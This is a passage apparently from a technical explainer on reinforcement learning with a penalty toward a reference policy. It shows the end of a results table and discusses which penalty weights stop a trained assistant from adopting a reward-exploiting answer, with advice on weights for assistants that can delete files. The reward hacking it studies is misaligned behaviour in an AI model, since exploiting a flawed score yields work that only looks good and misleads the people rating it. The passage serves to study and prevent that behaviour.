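| Same labels, but the exploit must be at most 1% as common as the routine answer | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Same strict limit, but the reference gives the better answer once in 100 attempts | 0.43 | 0.33 |

No penalty weight works in the first row. Some weight works once the score is more reliable, but none does when errors are also more harmful. In the last row, a weight works again because a better reference policy means the task requires less novelty. Developers could get such a policy by first training on demonstrations of the better answer.

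Nobody knows these numbers in advance, especially the score of an exploit that hasn't appeared yet. Developers can start with a small penalty weight if users can easily notice and correct the assistant's mistakes, then raise it when fresh human ratings begin to fall. If the assistant can delete files, they should start with a large weight, bound the scores, and loosen the penalty only after people have checked the kinds of action that a looser penalty would make common.
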